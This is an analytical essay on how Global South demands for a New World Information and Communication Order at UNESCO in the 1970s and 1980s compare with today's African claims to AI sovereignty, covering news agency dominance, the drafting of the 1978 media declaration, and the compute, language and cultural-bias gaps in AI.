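# Information sovereignty demands from the Global South, from the UNESCO debates to AI rules

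## What the UNESCO dispute was about

The New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO) was a programme that developing countries pursued in the 1970s and 1980s to change how news, broadcasting and communications technology moved around the world. They pursued it mostly inside UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. They complained that a few rich countries produced most of the news that crossed borders, including the news that poor countries received about one another. Western governments and newspaper owners objected that the programme would put the press under state control. The United States cited the programme as one reason for leaving UNESCO in 1984, Britain left a year later, and UNESCO dropped the subject in 1989.

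Many of the people who wrote this history also took part in it. Kaarle Nordenstreng, a Finnish media scholar, represented Finland at a founding meeting in Tunis, belonged to the three-person group that negotiated UNESCO's 1978 declaration on the mass media, and headed the Prague-based International Organization of Journalists for fourteen years. His description of the Western press campaign as a "Big Lie", in *The New World Information and Communication Order*, is therefore a participant's judgment. The documents he quotes can be assessed separately from his opinions, and they provide most of the history.

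### Free flow, balanced flow and information sovereignty

Free flow is the doctrine that information should cross borders without state restriction. Carlsson's *From NWICO to global governance of the information society* traces it to the United States late in the Second World War. Americans expected a post-war world open to their economy, with information as a key sector, and people everywhere were tired of wartime censorship and propaganda. UNESCO's founders wrote the "free flow of ideas by word and image" into its constitution in 1945, and a year later the UN General Assembly asked all states to protect the free flow of information within and across their borders.

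Balanced flow is the demand that poorer countries be able to send and shape information as well as receive it. Its supporters mostly presented it as the condition for free flow. Latin American and Caribbean governments, meeting under UNESCO's auspices in San José, Costa Rica, in 1976, held that the free flow principle could not apply until all their countries had equal access to sources and an equal part in controlling the international channels. The remedies that follow from this are news agencies, transmitters, cheaper cable rates and trained staff.

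Information sovereignty is a state's claim to decide how information and information systems from abroad operate on its territory. The San José governments came close to stating this claim when they asked for national policies for the "sovereign determination" of needs and priorities in the international flow of messages. The strongest form of the claim was prior consent, which required a foreign sender to get the receiving state's agreement before transmitting to its public. Pavlic and Hamelink (1985), in *The New International Economic Order*, a study commissioned by UNESCO, describe how the question came up in 1969 in the UN committee on outer space. Engineers expected satellites to beam television straight into homes. The Soviet Union wanted to make prior consent a legal duty, and the United States refused. In 1972 the General Assembly voted 102 to 1, with the United States opposed, to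 have the committee draft principles for such broadcasts.

States soon extended the claim from programmes to data. In 1972 the United States launched Landsat 1, a satellite that surveyed the earth's surface. A Soviet draft then proposed extending a state's sovereignty over its natural resources to information about them, so that nobody could pass on a satellite's findings without that state's consent. Argentina, supported by Brazil and others, went further and wanted to prohibit surveying without prior consent. The United States favoured open observation and free distribution of the results.

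The texts of the 1970s often conflated balanced flow with information sovereignty. But a government can build a news agency without blocking foreign reports, or block them without giving its own citizens any new means of speaking. Much of the later dispute was about which of these policies a given sentence allowed.

The sovereignty claim was not limited to poor countries. Nordenstreng points out that the United States and Europe later had much the same dispute over television quotas.

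### How both sides could cite Article 19

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948, served both camps. Article 19 gives everyone the right to hold opinions, express them, and "seek, receive and impart" information through any medium, "regardless of frontiers".

In 1969, American diplomats relied on the phrase "regardless of frontiers" to object to prior consent. They argued that if viewers have a right to receive broadcasts from any country, a government that requires broadcasts to be approved first obstructs that right.

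The developing countries relied on the word "impart". A right to impart information is worth little to people whose country has no transmitter and no news agency that anyone abroad reads. Ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, the main grouping of developing countries, made this argument in their New Delhi Declaration of 1976. They argued that where a few own the means of communication, freedom of information becomes the freedom of those owners to spread what they like "in the manner of their choosing", while everyone else in practice loses the right to inform and be informed. In *Die Mass Media Declaration (1978)*, the historian Homberg describes the same idea at UNESCO, where debaters treated the South's access to the North's news networks as a basic condition for realising human rights. Supporters could also cite Article 28, which entitles everyone to a "social and international order"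 that allows the other rights to be realised. Nordenstreng cites it to argue that the word "order" had been in the human rights canon since 1948.

Older UN texts also gave something to each side. The preamble to UNESCO's *Declaration on Fundamental Principles concerning the Contribution to the Mass Media* (1978) quotes Article 19 in full. It also quotes a 1946 General Assembly resolution that called freedom of information the touchstone of all other freedoms and attached to it a "moral obligation to seek the facts without prejudice". It then recalls a 1947 resolution inviting governments to combat false or distorted reports likely to harm relations between states. The declaration itself called for a free flow "and a wider and better balanced dissemination" of information, so each side could emphasize the part it preferred.

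Article 19 is a good basis for demanding transmitters and training, since a right means little if most people cannot use it, but it gives poor support to the demand for prior consent. The right belongs to "everyone", regardless of frontiers, and nothing in the wording entitles a government to choose what its public receives. Advocates of control had to rely instead on the general law of relations between states. UNESCO's members did something like this in Belgrade in 1980, in the fullest definition of NWICO they ever agreed. They listed eleven considerations on which the order "could" rest, including press freedom and the removal of obstacles to the free flow of information, and then added that it "should" rest on the principles of international law in the UN Charter. Nordenstreng thinks the eleven points favoured the West and the final clause mattered most, because it placed the mass media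 within the framework of international law.

The New Delhi Declaration called for a right to inform and be informed "objectively and accurately", but Article 19 has no accuracy test. Someone would have to judge accuracy, and critics assumed it would be a government.

### The parties

The Non-Aligned Movement brought together states, most of them former colonies, that had joined neither Cold War alliance. It grew out of an Asian-African conference at Bandung, Indonesia, in 1955 and held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961, with the leaders of Indonesia, India, Ghana, Egypt and Yugoslavia in the main roles. By 1973 it had 75 members, a majority of the UN's member states. Nordenstreng (2010), in *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO*, mentions that some of the movement's members were at war with each other, such as Uganda and Tanzania. Carlsson finds their united front on information remarkable,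 given how far they differed in ideology and in their leanings towards Washington or Moscow. The report of their 1976 symposium in Tunis complained in the same passage of distortion by the big news agencies and of state control wherever a government held a monopoly over the media.

The Soviet Union and its allies usually voted with the non-aligned countries, but for their own reasons. Since the early 1970s Moscow had been promoting rules that would bind news agencies and foreign broadcasters to principles of international law, and UNESCO's media declaration began as a Soviet initiative. Nordenstreng describes a "natural alliance" without any formal agreement. Orthodox East European communists saw some non-aligned ideas, such as interdependence, as a threat to Marxist-Leninist doctrine.

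The United States defended free flow more firmly than other Western governments did. Sweden and Canada proposed the working group that took up satellite broadcasting after the 1969 clash. Sweden also brought the "right to communicate", an idea of the French media expert Jean d'Arcy, into UNESCO's programme. The Dutch government paid much of the cost of a 1977 conference on a legal framework for the media. President Urho Kekkonen of neutral Finland spoke of "communication imperialism" in 1973.

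The press was also divided, roughly between those who owned newspapers and those who worked for them. American publishers founded the World Press Freedom Committee to fight the new order, and the Inter-American Press Association and the International Press Institute campaigned alongside it. Organisations of working journalists, excluding editors and publishers, formed a loose group under UNESCO's auspices in 1978. In 1983 the group wrote support for a new information order into a code of professional ethics. Nordenstreng says the code reflected the opinion of most of the world's organised journalists, though he led one of the federations concerned and may not be impartial.

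### What UNESCO could and could not do

UNESCO's members meet every two years in its General Conference, where each state has one vote, whatever its size or budget contribution, and most decisions need only a simple majority. The West could therefore lose when the non-aligned states and the Soviet bloc voted together. It lost in 1972, when the Conference adopted a declaration of principles on satellite broadcasting by 55 votes to 7, with 22 abstentions. Like the General Assembly's vote that year, the declaration leaned towards prior consent.

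Winning a vote at UNESCO brought very little legal power. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the current edition of the 1945 text, the General Conference can adopt a recommendation by simple majority and an international convention by two thirds. In either case, a member's duty is to submit the text to its own competent authorities within a year, and those authorities may decline to act on it. Even that duty did not apply to the declarations that UNESCO's members adopted on satellites in 1972 and the mass media in 1978, because the article on recommendations and conventions does not mention declarations. UNESCO may not intervene in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and any member can leave by giving notice, which takes effect on 31 December of the following year.

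Carlsson separates UNESCO's role in setting norms from its role in giving assistance. Under the first, she counts eight international agreements on information and communication in the 1970s. UNESCO could also commission studies, the best known of which was *Many Voices, One World* (1980), the report of a sixteen-member commission under the Irish diplomat Seán MacBride. It could convene governments by region, as it did in Latin America, Asia and Africa. To fund projects, its members created the International Programme for the Development of Communication, which channelled aid to media in poorer countries.

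The argument was heated even though none of this was legally binding. Nordenstreng attributes the crisis at the 1976 General Conference in Nairobi to disagreement among members over whether UNESCO had any authority to set standards for the media. Even a standard without legal force can be useful, because a ministry drafting a press law can cite it as world opinion, and an editor resisting that law then has to argue against the UN as well as the ministry.

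### The economic order alongside it

The information programme took its name and much of its reasoning from the New International Economic Order. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on establishing that order on 1 May 1974, and a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States that December. Developing countries wanted better terms of trade, control over their own natural resources, power to regulate foreign companies, and access to technology. In Carlsson's judgement, the oil exporters' success in 1973 had given the non-aligned countries an unprecedented bargaining position.

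Non-aligned heads of state linked the demands for new information and economic orders at their Colombo summit in 1976, declaring a new order in information "as vital as a new international economic order". They argued that dependence on foreign sources of information holds back political and economic growth, so a country cannot become self-reliant in one field while staying dependent in the other. Pavlic and Hamelink, who take self-reliance as the common principle of both orders, thought the debate had focused too narrowly on newspapers and news agencies. They saw computing and telecommunications as the "command and control system" for all other technologies, and expected whoever controlled them to hold the power over major social decisions.

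Explaining the link between the proposed economic and information orders was harder than asserting it. Pavlic and Hamelink admitted that much of the writing on the subject rested on assumptions rather than evidence. The MacBride Commission was instructed to examine the link but, Carlsson notes, could not specify it. The UN General Assembly was still connecting the two in the mid-1980s, when it cited the economic declaration and UNESCO's media declaration together in a resolution under the heading *Questions relating to information*.

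### From Algiers to Windhoek

- September 1973: The Non-Aligned summit in Algiers declared that imperialism also operated in the cultural and social fields, and called for joint action on mass communications.
- January 1975: Tanjug, the Yugoslav news agency, began relaying reports for a pool of eleven non-aligned agencies.
- March 1976: A non-aligned symposium in Tunis called for the "decolonisation of information" and a new international order to bring it about.
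- July 1976: Non-aligned ministers in New Delhi formally established the press agencies pool and adopted their declaration on the imbalance in world news.
- July 1976: Latin American and Caribbean governments met in San José for the first regional intergovernmental conference on communication policies.
- August 1976: The Colombo summit endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.
- November 1976: UNESCO's General Conference in Nairobi postponed the media declaration and authorised the study that became the MacBride Commission's.
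- November 1978: The General Conference in Paris adopted the media declaration by consensus.
- December 1978: The UN General Assembly affirmed, also by consensus, the need for a new world information and communication order.
- 1980: African governments, meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, declared that their development would depend increasingly on collective self-reliance, in communication as in economics.
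- Autumn 1980: The General Conference in Belgrade received the MacBride report, agreed its definition of NWICO and set up the aid programme.
- 1981: Press organisations met at Talloires in France and issued a declaration against the new order.
- 1984 and 1985: The United States and then Britain left UNESCO.
- 1989: The General Conference took NWICO off its agenda.
- May 1991: African newspaper journalists meeting in Windhoek, Namibia, adopted a declaration in favour of a free, independent and pluralistic press, which UNESCO later endorsed.

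### Why the history is back in use

People who had worked on the MacBride report were recommending it again before the current round of AI policy. Juan Somavia, a Chilean diplomat, had been a member of the MacBride commission. In *Revisiting 45 years of history in communication policies*, which is about social media and personal data, he and Nordenstreng argue that five large internet platforms now hold the place that four Western news agencies held in the 1970s, and that the commission would serve as a model for new global talks.

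AI has since brought the older vocabulary back into official documents. The African Union adopted a non-binding Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, and in April 2026 its Peace and Security Council called for African AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to develop, host, regulate and use AI with meaningful autonomy from foreign suppliers. These texts, and several national ones, refer to dependence on foreign technology and to systems that carry foreign worldviews. Their demands cover control of data, rules on synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered) and conditions on foreign models, which are AI models that an organisation outside the country built and controls. Some of the texts are unenforceable strategies, and others are criminal bills.

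## How dependent countries were on foreign news, and are on foreign AI

The complaint about news mainly concerned four agencies: Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI) in the United States, Reuters in Britain, and Agence France-Presse (AFP) in France. African governments now make a similar complaint about AI models and computers owned by foreign companies. Researchers have tried to test the factual claims behind both complaints.

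Few people at the time disputed that the four agencies dominated foreign news. Wolfe's 1980 law journal article *A New International Information Order* calls them the major source of foreign news in developing countries and the world's primary source of news about those countries. It quotes a rule of thumb among journalists with foreign experience: AFP and Reuters led in Africa, UPI and AP led in Latin America, and all four competed in Asia, with Reuters probably ahead.

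This pattern had colonial roots, and it once disadvantaged Americans too. *The International News Agencies and the New World Information Order* (Atabek, 1996) describes how Reuters, the French agency Havas and the German agency Wolff formed a cartel in 1859 and divided the world into three territories for collecting and selling news. AP later joined as a junior partner that could gather news only inside the United States. In the 1920s and 1930s Americans protested that Europeans controlled the foreign news they read, and AP left the cartel in the early 1930s. Developing countries made much the same complaint forty years later, when two of the four dominant agencies were American.

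### The 80 per cent figure

Complaints about dependence on foreign news usually cite a figure of 80 per cent. In a typical version, the Kenyan media scholar Levi Obonyo wrote in Media Development (2021) that about 80 per cent of the international news in the world's newsrooms came from the four big news agencies, CNN and the BBC, and that only about 20 per cent of this news dealt with developing countries, where almost three-quarters of the world's people lived. Obonyo took this from a 2002 paper by Ojo, but Mustapha Masmoudi, the Tunisian information minister who sat on the MacBride Commission, had used nearly the same proportions in a paper for the Commission in the late 1970s. Masmoudi attributed the 80 per cent to the big agencies alone. CNN did not go on air until 1980, so someone later added the broadcasters without changing the total.

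Masmoudi's paper set out grievances and remedies, and did not describe any count behind its percentage. Later writers changed what the percentage measured. The 1987 edition of McPhail's *Electronic Colonialism* repeats an estimate that five agencies, with the Soviet agency TASS as the fifth, put out about 90 per cent "of all of the world's information". *Global Media development 1940s–1970s*, on the media history site Revolutions in Communication, puts the share of the world's news, films and broadcast programmes that travelled from North to South at 80 per cent or more. These figures measure different things, and none comes with an explanation of how it was calculated.

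If the big agencies' share is measured by words sent out, 80 per cent is far too low. Atabek reports that in 1987 the big four and TASS together distributed 46.5 million words a day, while five agencies that developing countries supported distributed 263,000. The big four and TASS therefore sent out more than 99 per cent of the combined total. But most of what an agency transmits never reaches a reader, so output is a poor guide to what people read.

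The better evidence is on what newspapers printed. Atabek cites an analysis of fourteen Asian newspapers in 1977 that traced more than three-quarters of their non-local news about the Third World to the big four. Obonyo puts the Western agencies' share in Nigeria at 60 to 70 per cent in the mid-1980s. So 80 per cent is a slightly high but reasonable estimate of the big agencies' share of foreign news in African and Asian papers. It has no support as a share of all the world's news, since most papers print mostly domestic news.

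Even the careful counts may understate dependence on foreign news because they rely on credit lines. Atabek notes that many national agencies did little more than pass on what the big agencies sent them, so a story credited to a national agency may have been written by Reuters.

On *The Third World and the Press*, an episode of the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the AP executive Stanley Swinton answered the charge that only a quarter of the stories on the international wires came from the Third World. He said that the share rose to slightly over half if one included stories that also had a First World connection, and that seven-eighths of AP's full-time staff abroad were not Americans. Both points are relevant to the charge of neglect, but they do little to answer the complaint about who chose the stories. AP served more than 1,200 newspapers in the United States,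 and Atabek argues that all the big agencies wrote for their paying audiences in rich countries, whose tastes they had to follow. Reuters hardly depended on newspapers. By 1984 it earned only 5 per cent of its revenue from media customers and most of the rest from financial data, so a newspaper in Accra or Colombo had very little leverage over it.

### Television programmes

Trade in television was easier to measure than trade in news because broadcasters publish schedules. UNESCO's *Television Traffic* (1974), by Nordenstreng and Tapio Varis at the University of Tampere in Finland, recorded what stations in different countries showed, how much of it they had imported, and the networks through which they bought and exchanged programmes. The United States exported well over 100,000 hours of programmes a year and imported only 1 or 2 per cent of what its stations showed. Most of the programmes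 traded between countries were entertainment.

The result supported the developing countries' complaint, but poverty was not the only cause of heavy importing. Iceland and New Zealand, both rich and small, imported more than half of their programmes. A small country has few viewers over whom to spread the cost of making a drama series, and an American series that has already recovered its costs at home is cheap to buy. The inventory counted hours offered rather than hours watched, so it could not measure how much influence the imports had.

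A decade later, the Latin American journal Chasqui interviewed Varis about the international flow of television programmes in *Flujo internacional de programas de televisión*. Varis repeated the survey in 1983 and found that imports made up about a third of programming on average, about the same as ten years before.

### What the media of 29 countries reported

The most ambitious test of the accusations about news began in 1978, when UNESCO asked the International Association for Mass Communication Research to study how the media of different countries reported on foreigners. UNESCO published the final report, *Foreign News in the Media*, by Annabelle Sreberny-Mohammadi, Nordenstreng, Frank Ugboajah and Robert Stevenson, in 1985. Teams in 29 countries across the Americas, Africa, the Middle East, Asia, and Eastern and Western Europe followed selected newspapers and broadcasts in 1979. They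 measured the amount of foreign news and also analysed the material qualitatively, partly to look for omissions, which a count cannot detect.

Schulz (2001), in *Foreign News in Leading Newspapers of Western and Post-Communist Countries*, concludes that the results justified several of the criticisms but not all. North America and Western Europe got attention nearly everywhere. Developing regions got little attention outside their own neighbourhood, so an African reader would have learned little about Latin America. This matched the complaint that developing countries were invisible to one another.

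Media everywhere gave the most attention to their own part of the world, a pattern Schulz calls "universal regionalism". If the agencies in London, Paris and New York had dictated the news agenda, papers in Africa and Asia should have looked more or less like papers in those cities, but they did not.

This finding is compatible with the Asian count of 1977. An editor in Asia could depend on Reuters for most stories about other Asian countries and still be fairly free to decide that those stories belonged in the paper and that a British by-election did not. The remaining complaint is that editors could choose only from what the agency had covered, in reports written mainly for other readers.

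Stevenson drew a more favourable conclusion for the agencies than some of his co-authors did. He and Donald Shaw also edited *Foreign News and the New World Information Order* (1984), which analysed the media of 17 Third World countries and the output of the four Western agencies. Its contributors found little sign that the agencies ignored the Third World or singled it out for bad news. The US Information Agency, the American government's overseas publicity arm, paid for that work, and UNESCO had sponsored the larger study, so each side in the dispute had funded research. The *Background Notes* to a follow-up project mention "differing interpretations of the data", which understates the disagreement.

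The follow-up covered two weeks of news in almost 40 countries in September 1995. Schulz used part of it to compare fourteen leading dailies, seven from post-communist countries and seven from the West. After their own country, most of them mentioned the United States most often. The exceptions were papers in Estonia, Armenia and Ukraine, which still mentioned Russia most. Schulz concludes that closeness and economic power largely determine which countries get into the news, and that several arguments from the UNESCO debate still held. He acknowledges that the project ran short of money, that the coding differed between countries, and that too few of the same papers appeared in both studies for a direct comparison with 1979. None of his fourteen papers came from Africa, Latin America, or Asia outside the former Soviet Union, so they are weak evidence about the countries that had complained.

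### African news today

More recent counts show that African media's dependence on foreign agencies has fallen but not disappeared. In 2021 the advocacy group Africa No Filter reviewed how African media cover other African countries. According to Obonyo, it found that news agencies supplied 43 per cent of the stories, and that only 19 per cent of those agency stories came from agencies based in Africa. Agencies based elsewhere therefore supplied about 35 per cent of all the stories. *New Report on African media shows western sources dominate*, in The Guardian Nigeria, similarly attributes a third of the coverage to non-African sources, and a quarter to AFP and the BBC alone. Of the outlets surveyed, 63 per cent had no correspondent in another African country, which editors blamed on a lack of money.

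China has spent heavily on supplying news to African media. *Who Set the Narrative* (Madrid-Morales, 2021) looked for Chinese sources in coverage of China and COVID-19, using 500,000 written stories from 30 African countries in the first half of 2020. In both English-speaking and French-speaking countries, outlets were much less likely to use material from Chinese media such as Xinhua than from Reuters or AFP. Editors evidently cared about more than availability and price.

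### Electricity, computers and the cloud

The physical gap is wider for AI than it ever was for news. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Data centre use was around 540 kilowatt-hours per person in the United States and less than one in Africa. Africa has roughly 1.5 billion people, so it accounted for less than half of one per cent of the world total. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, so a government there that wants to attract data centres is also deciding who gets power.

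Most data centres in Africa cannot train or run large models because they lack the specialised chips this requires. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) examined where the big cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, had installed such chips. It sorted countries into three groups: those with chips good enough to develop advanced models, those with chips better suited to running finished ones, and "compute deserts" with neither. Most African countries were compute deserts. The survey covered only public clouds, so it would have missed machines owned by universities or governments.

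Foreign companies own much of the cloud capacity in Africa. Microsoft opened data centre regions in Johannesburg and Cape Town in 2019, Amazon opened one in Cape Town in 2020, and Google opened one in Johannesburg in 2024. China's Huawei also sells cloud services from South Africa. South African police can search a data centre in the country with a warrant, but if its owner is American, American courts can also order the company to hand over data it stores there, under a 2018 law. Data localisation, a legal duty to keep certain data inside the country, keeps that data within reach of local police but does not protect it from such American orders.

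As with television, rich countries are dependent too. Most of Europe also rents its cloud computing from American companies, and nearly everyone buys advanced chips that Nvidia designed and a single Taiwanese company made. African countries have fewer alternatives and spend less, so they have about as much influence over their suppliers as the newspaper in Accra had over Reuters.

### Languages and values

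A model's usefulness depends on the language people use with it. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo, Azime and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models on three kinds of task, which people had translated into 17 African languages: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, and answering multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. All the models did considerably worse in the African languages than in English or French. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached 63 per cent of the score of the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

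Those models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date. A more important finding for policy is that some of the larger models did markedly better when the researchers first had the questions machine-translated into English. This suggests that some of the wrong answers came from failing to understand the question rather than from not knowing the answer. Translation is an easy remedy for those errors, but it does not help with facts about a place that nobody has written down in any language the model learned from. It also leaves English as the language in which the work is done, and the Continental AI Strategy also remarks on the dominance of English.

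The closest equivalent for AI to the charge that foreign news carried a foreign worldview comes from studies that give models questions from opinion polls. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg, Baker and colleagues (2024) asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as religion, trust, and attitudes to authority and homosexuality. They compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. By default, all five models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

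The researchers then told the models to answer as a person from a given country would. With the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to the real ones for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. A developer can therefore reduce the bias for most countries with one sentence of instruction, though for the rest it did not help or made the answers less accurate. Durmus, Nguyen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, ran a similar test on an Anthropic model. They found that answers on behalf of a country could slip into stereotypes about it, and that asking the question in another language did not reliably produce the views of its speakers.

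How much these results show is debatable. Few people ask a chatbot whether they should trust strangers on a scale from one to ten, and a model whose survey answers resemble those of Scandinavians may still give sensible advice about a land dispute in Kenya. The tests also cover only a few models at one point in time, and developers can change how a model responds between versions. The worldview claim is therefore about as well supported as the old claim about the agencies. The tilt was real in the systems that researchers tested, but its effect on the people who used them is much harder to establish.

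### A dispatch and an answer

Foreign news and foreign AI answers reach the public by different routes. The 1981 edition of McPhail's *Electronic Colonialism* quotes the journalist Mort Rosenblum, who said that a chain of editors could shorten, lengthen, rewrite or throw away an agency dispatch. Editors like these produced the regional bias that the 29-country study recorded. A foreign chatbot answers its user directly, so no one in the country has the chance to drop the answer.

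A Kenyan company that builds a farming service on a foreign model can write the model's standing instructions, supply its own documents and block topics, which is a kind of editorial work. Whether a country has editors for AI depends largely on whether people there build products or only use the developer's own app. This part of the old argument about news still applies to AI in a changed form, and it supports training and local software companies more than control at the border.

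AI answers are also harder to scrutinize than foreign news because they are private. Everyone could read the same newspaper, so a government that objected to a story could answer it. Wolfe records that Somalia's ambassador to the United States, who thought the *Washington Post* was running a hostile campaign, wrote to the paper in November 1977 and had the letter printed. Researchers could also buy the papers and count their stories. A model writes each user a separate answer that nobody else sees, and the answer may change with the wording or the latest update. Outsiders can only test the model with their own questions and hope that those resemble what people ask. The new demands therefore have a stronger case for access by independent testers than the old ones had, because researchers could study newspapers without special access.

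Suppliers can also withdraw a model. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers' access from countries it does not serve, including China, and developers of closed models routinely retire old versions on their own schedule. A newspaper that lost its UPI service still had its archive and could subscribe to one of the other three agencies. A clinic whose software calls a closed model stops getting answers on the day the owner switches it off, though the software can often switch to a competitor's model with modest changes if the competitor serves the country and somebody tests the replacement. For both news and AI, the risk depends on how many independent suppliers there are. A foreign government that restricts all of its companies at once could cut off several suppliers together.

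Samarajiwa (1982), in *Access to the Worldwide Market in News*, asked whether a news agency based in the Third World could enter the existing market, and found large obstacles: high starting and running costs, advantages of size, and established agencies that sold their product cheaply abroad. Buyers who disliked the big agencies had few alternatives. Samarajiwa argued that these obstacles undercut the Western case for a free flow of news, which presupposes a market that newcomers can enter.

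The same argument applies more strongly to AI, because more of the money must be spent before there is a useful product. A news agency with ten reporters produces some useful news on its first day and can grow from there, but a model much weaker than the leading ones can't partly replace them in the same way, since a user who wants a contract checked will go to the better one. Stanford's *AI Index* (2024) put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about 78 million dollars, before salaries, and that model is now several generations old. McPhail put the cost of placing and equipping one foreign correspondent for a year at about 100,000 dollars. Even after allowing for inflation, the cost of one training run in 2022 would have paid for more than 200 correspondents for a year.

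Open-weight models are the strongest reason to think that dependence on foreign AI is easier to escape than dependence on foreign news was. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anybody can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further on local languages. The developer cannot switch off a copy that somebody else is running. A downloaded model keeps its abilities, though its knowledge goes out of date. A newspaper could copy old agency stories, but it depended on the agency's reporters for new ones.

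Running a copy of a openly released model reduces this dependence only partly. The copy still needs chips and electricity, so the infrastructure gap remains. The developer still decides whether to release the next version and on what licence terms. Adapting a model also takes skilled people and good text in the language concerned. For many African languages, somebody would first have to collect that text.

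The UNESCO argument fits AI best in what it says about the direction of the flow. Richard Vincent, in the same issue of Media Development, summarises the theory of the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung: events in poor countries become stories only after editors in rich ones have approved them, and the stories are then sold back to the poor countries. Users of foreign AI services likewise send out questions, documents and corrections, and get back a product that somebody else has made partly from similar material. Samarajiwa saw a chance to bargain, because the news agencies needed reporters on the ground and governments could offer access in exchange for equal facilities for their own agencies. Governments could now offer AI developers speech recordings, public records and large customers such as health ministries. Their bargaining position is weaker than it was with the news agencies,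 because a developer can take much of its text from the open web without asking any government, but it is much stronger for languages that hardly appear there than for others.

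## How UNESCO texts came to be read as cover for censorship

Even the American officials who fought the new order accepted that poor countries depended on foreign news. John Reinhardt, who led the United States delegation to UNESCO's conferences in 1976 and 1978, told a congressional subcommittee in July 1979 that hardly anyone disputed this (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *UNESCO and Freedom of Information*, 1979). But he objected to a tendency to write duties for the world's press that governments or international bodies would police. The evidence for that tendency was a few sentences that diplomats rewrote several times between 1974 and 1980.

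### State responsibility in the Nairobi draft

The declaration on the mass media began as a Soviet proposal against war propaganda. *Declaracion sobre los principios fundamentales relativos a la contribucion de los medios* (1979), a UNESCO Secretariat document of September 1978 printed in the Dominican journal Estudios Sociales, traces its drafting. In 1970 the General Conference condemned the use of the media to promote war, racism and hatred between peoples, and invited states to act against it, particularly through legislation. In 1972 it asked for a declaration on how the media should be used for peace. A Swedish professor, Hilding Eek, wrote the first version. Experts and then governments amended it, and the revised text went to the General Conference in Nairobi in 1976.

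Two of the declaration's articles caused most of the controversy. Article VI allowed governments to pass laws supporting the declaration's aims, within their own constitutions and existing treaties. Article XII made states "responsible for the activities in the international sphere" of every newspaper, news agency and broadcaster under their authority. Revolutions in Communication traces this wording to a Soviet proposal at a UNESCO meeting in 1975.

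States normally answer to other states only for what their own officials do, but Article XII would have made them answer for private news media too. If Associated Press had wrongly reported that an African president was dying, his government could have held the United States responsible, which would have given the US government a reason to supervise the agency. International law already had a similar arrangement in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for what private companies do in space and therefore requires them to authorise and continually supervise those companies. Those duties are sensible for rockets, but for newspapers they would mean licensing and censorship.

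The phrase "in the international sphere" was a weak limit, since news agencies work across borders and any local story can be picked up abroad. The Secretariat left the phrase out when it quoted the article in its Spanish document of 1978.

The aims were hard to oppose. Most of southern Africa was still under white minority rule, and a representative of the Namibian liberation movement SWAPO complained at UNESCO in 1978 that Western media reported those regimes' aggression favourably. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which came into force in 1976, already required its parties to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to racial hatred. The International Press Institute, an association of editors, replied that such worthy aims could be used to justify controls on the press. Lunghi (1981), in *UNESCO's threat to press freedom*, adds that the draft contained a great deal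 about the duties of the media but nothing about the flow of information inside countries. He thought the Soviet Union mainly wanted a justification for silencing non-communist radio stations that its citizens could hear.

American delegates had a more recent reason to object. Two years before Nairobi, newspaper reporting had helped force President Nixon out of office, and McPhail thinks Watergate made the idea of state responsibility for the press especially unwelcome in the United States. The Nairobi delegates spent days on Article XII before they agreed to postpone the whole text.

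In its 1978 document, the UNESCO Secretariat conceded to critics that the earlier drafts were ambiguous, especially in Articles VI and XII, and could be read as permission for governments to control the media.

### Rewriting the declaration in 1978

The Secretariat sent a revised version to about a hundred prominent people in 1977. Some were satisfied with it, and others thought any declaration would be useless. The Secretariat then worked with a new group of consultants to produce the draft of September 1978, which dropped state responsibility and the invitation to legislate. It also changed the title from the "use" of the mass media to their "contribution", since "use" implied that somebody would be using them.

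Article XI of the new draft left unclear which media it covered. It gave states the duty "to ensure that the mass media coming directly under their jurisdiction" acted in conformity with the declaration. In English, "directly" suggests state broadcasters only, and the Secretariat explained that it had tried to allow for the media's different legal position in different countries. But the Spanish version refers to media legally placed under the state's authority, which could include every newspaper. UNESCO issued such texts in five languages, and each government could be expected to rely on the version in its own language.

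The draft also gave the media a duty to avoid any justification of war, racism, colonialism or neo-colonialism. The 1966 covenant prohibits advocacy of hatred only where it amounts to incitement. "Neo-colonialism" has no settled legal meaning, so a newspaper that defended a foreign mining company's contract might have broken this rule.

When the General Conference met in Paris that autumn, the British minister Judith Hart deplored the sex and trivia in British newspapers for much of her speech, but still asked delegates to postpone the declaration. John Roberts, speaking for Canada, argued that governments learn what a society needs only from an informed public, so neither politicians nor officials should have a role in managing or correcting the press. UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, defended the September draft when the conference opened, but four weeks later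 he presented a compromise in person. The committee approved it by 90 votes to 3, and the full conference then adopted it without a vote.

| Subject | Draft of September 1978 | Declaration adopted in November 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | See that media under their jurisdiction comply | Help media in developing countries obtain resources |
| Kind of news | "Accurate, complete and objective" information in free, reciprocal and balanced circulation | A free flow and a wider and better balanced dissemination of information |
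| Journalists | Work in conformity with the declaration; have a legal status and protection | Have freedom to report, the fullest possible access to information, and protection |
| Content | Duty to avoid any justification of listed evils, including neo-colonialism | No such duty; media help by informing peoples about one another |
| Reply | Media should carry the version of states, institutions or individuals who feel harmed | The views of those who feel harmed should be disseminated |

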